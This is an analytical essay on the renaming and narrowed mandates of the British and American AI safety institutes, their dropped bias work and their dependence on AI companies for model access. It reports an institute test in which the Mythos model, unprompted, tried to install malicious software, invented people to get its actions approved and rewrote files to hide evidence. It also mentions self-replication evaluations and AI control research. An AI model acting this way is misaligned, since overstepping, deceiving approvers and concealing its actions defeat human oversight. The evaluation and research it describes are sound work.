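| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of companies' models | More tests, and regular public reports |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not a main subject | A new team working with the Home Office, the interior ministry |
| Loss of control | Part of the original remit | Larger research program and tests of unauthorized behavior |
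| Misinformation | Part of the original remit | Absent from Kyle's letter, but research on AI persuasion continued |
| Bias | Part of the original remit | Left to other government programs |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the tasks in 2024 overviews | Explicitly excluded |

Neither of two 2024 overviews, *AI Safety Institutes* and Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, listed freedom of speech among the institute's tasks. Kyle was therefore partly promising to end work the institute was not doing, which suggests he was speaking mainly to Washington. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025).

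The institute's work on the risk of losing control of AI grew after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. In April 2025 it published tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself to other computers. That July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Its first report on trends in advanced AI, published in December, mostly covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and safeguards, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report also described early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

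By the summer of 2026 the institute had reported more worrying behaviour. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos, without being told to, tried to install malicious software, invented people to get its actions approved and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

Research on persuasion also continued. In 2025 researchers from the institute and several universities published experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with 19 language models. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, so this was effectively research on misinformation, though it was not called that.

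The real loss was work on bias. In his letter, Kyle pointed to a government competition for projects that reduce discrimination by AI, which had opened in 2023 with about £400,000, a tiny sum compared with the institute's budget. Politics caused this change, since Kyle offered no evidence that bias had become less harmful. He did have evidence for adding work on security, because models were getting better at tasks relevant to weapons and hacking.

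The institute did not need the new name to survive. Its funding was secure by government standards, with a commitment to maintain yearly spending until 2030. The change may have been needed to stay on good terms with Washington, which regulates most of the companies the institute tests. If so, it kept relations calm for only a year or so. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had examined them.

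### The American mandate

The American institute's mandate changed more. In 2024 its research included deepfake detection, model security and testing standards. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from a new agreement with its outside research partners and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". When the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, the commerce secretary named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks". The list did not include loss of control, but a White House plan published in July included the center in a research program on controlling AI systems.

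Under the same plan, NIST, the center's parent agency, was to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. But the center still tested for misinformation from China. That September, it measured how often models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading claims favored by the Chinese Communist Party.

Politics caused the American change too, and in this case the institute probably did have to narrow its work to survive. By February 2025 it had neither a statute nor an executive order behind it, its director had left, and journalists were reporting plans for large layoffs at NIST that would have included many of the institute's staff. If it had insisted on studying fairness in 2025, it would probably have been closed within months, and the later tests of Chinese models would have happened elsewhere, if at all.

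### Complaints from both sides

People working on the everyday harms of AI had worried for years that catastrophic risk was taking all the attention. Deborah Raji had made that complaint about congressional fellows. After the British renaming, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the renamed institute's partnership with the defense ministry's laboratory, arguing that advanced models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous when armed forces use them.

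People worried about catastrophe were also unhappy with the new name, which the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Safety engineers try to prevent accidents, while security officials try to stop enemies. An official who thinks only about enemies will ask whether a terrorist could use a model to make a weapon, but may never ask whether the model could do harm with no terrorist involved.

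In Britain the first complaint has held up better, because the institute stopped working on bias while expanding its work on models that act on their own. In the United States both groups had reason to complain. But the focus on national security did not always displace research on AI systems going wrong. The institute caught Mythos inventing people during cybersecurity tests, so work done under a mandate to study hacking also produced evidence about loss of control.

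### How evaluators depend on companies

The government funds the British institute, so companies do not pay for its verdicts, but they do control whether it can test their models. In September 2026 the institute confirmed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

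Companies also fund outside research. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers of the Alignment Project, and OpenAI later promised it about £5.6 million. This funding is separate from the evaluations, but a government that advertises a company's contribution has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Free use of models, which METR accepts and the British biological laboratory will receive, creates a weaker version of the same problem.

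Hiring from AI companies is harder to avoid, because few people who haven't worked at one know how to test an advanced model. According to the Centre for Future Generations, 81 days after its founding the British institute had hired staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Their expertise is worth having, but some of them may want to go back, so the institute could require a waiting period before evaluators join a company whose models they have tested.

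There is no public evidence that the British institute has softened a result to please a company, and it has published some very unflattering ones. But pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat are a warning. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI company does not pay the institute per test, but it can end the arrangement, as a Gujarati factory could by hiring a different auditor. A law requiring companies to provide access would remove that threat. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the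 measures Narayan announced in October placed no obligation on AI developers.

Researchers could look for the effect of this dependence by comparing the institute's reports on open and closed models. Testers can download an open model such as Kimi K3 without anyone's permission, but they need OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased GPT. If the institute reported fewer failures in closed models, or took longer to publish them, companies might be influencing it. Closed models may also have better safeguards, so the researchers would need to compare models that performed similarly in private tests. The institute could make any influence easier to detect by copying the IPCC, which publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts along with the authors' replies. It could publish each change a company requested and whether the institute accepted it, leaving out technical details that would help an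 attacker.
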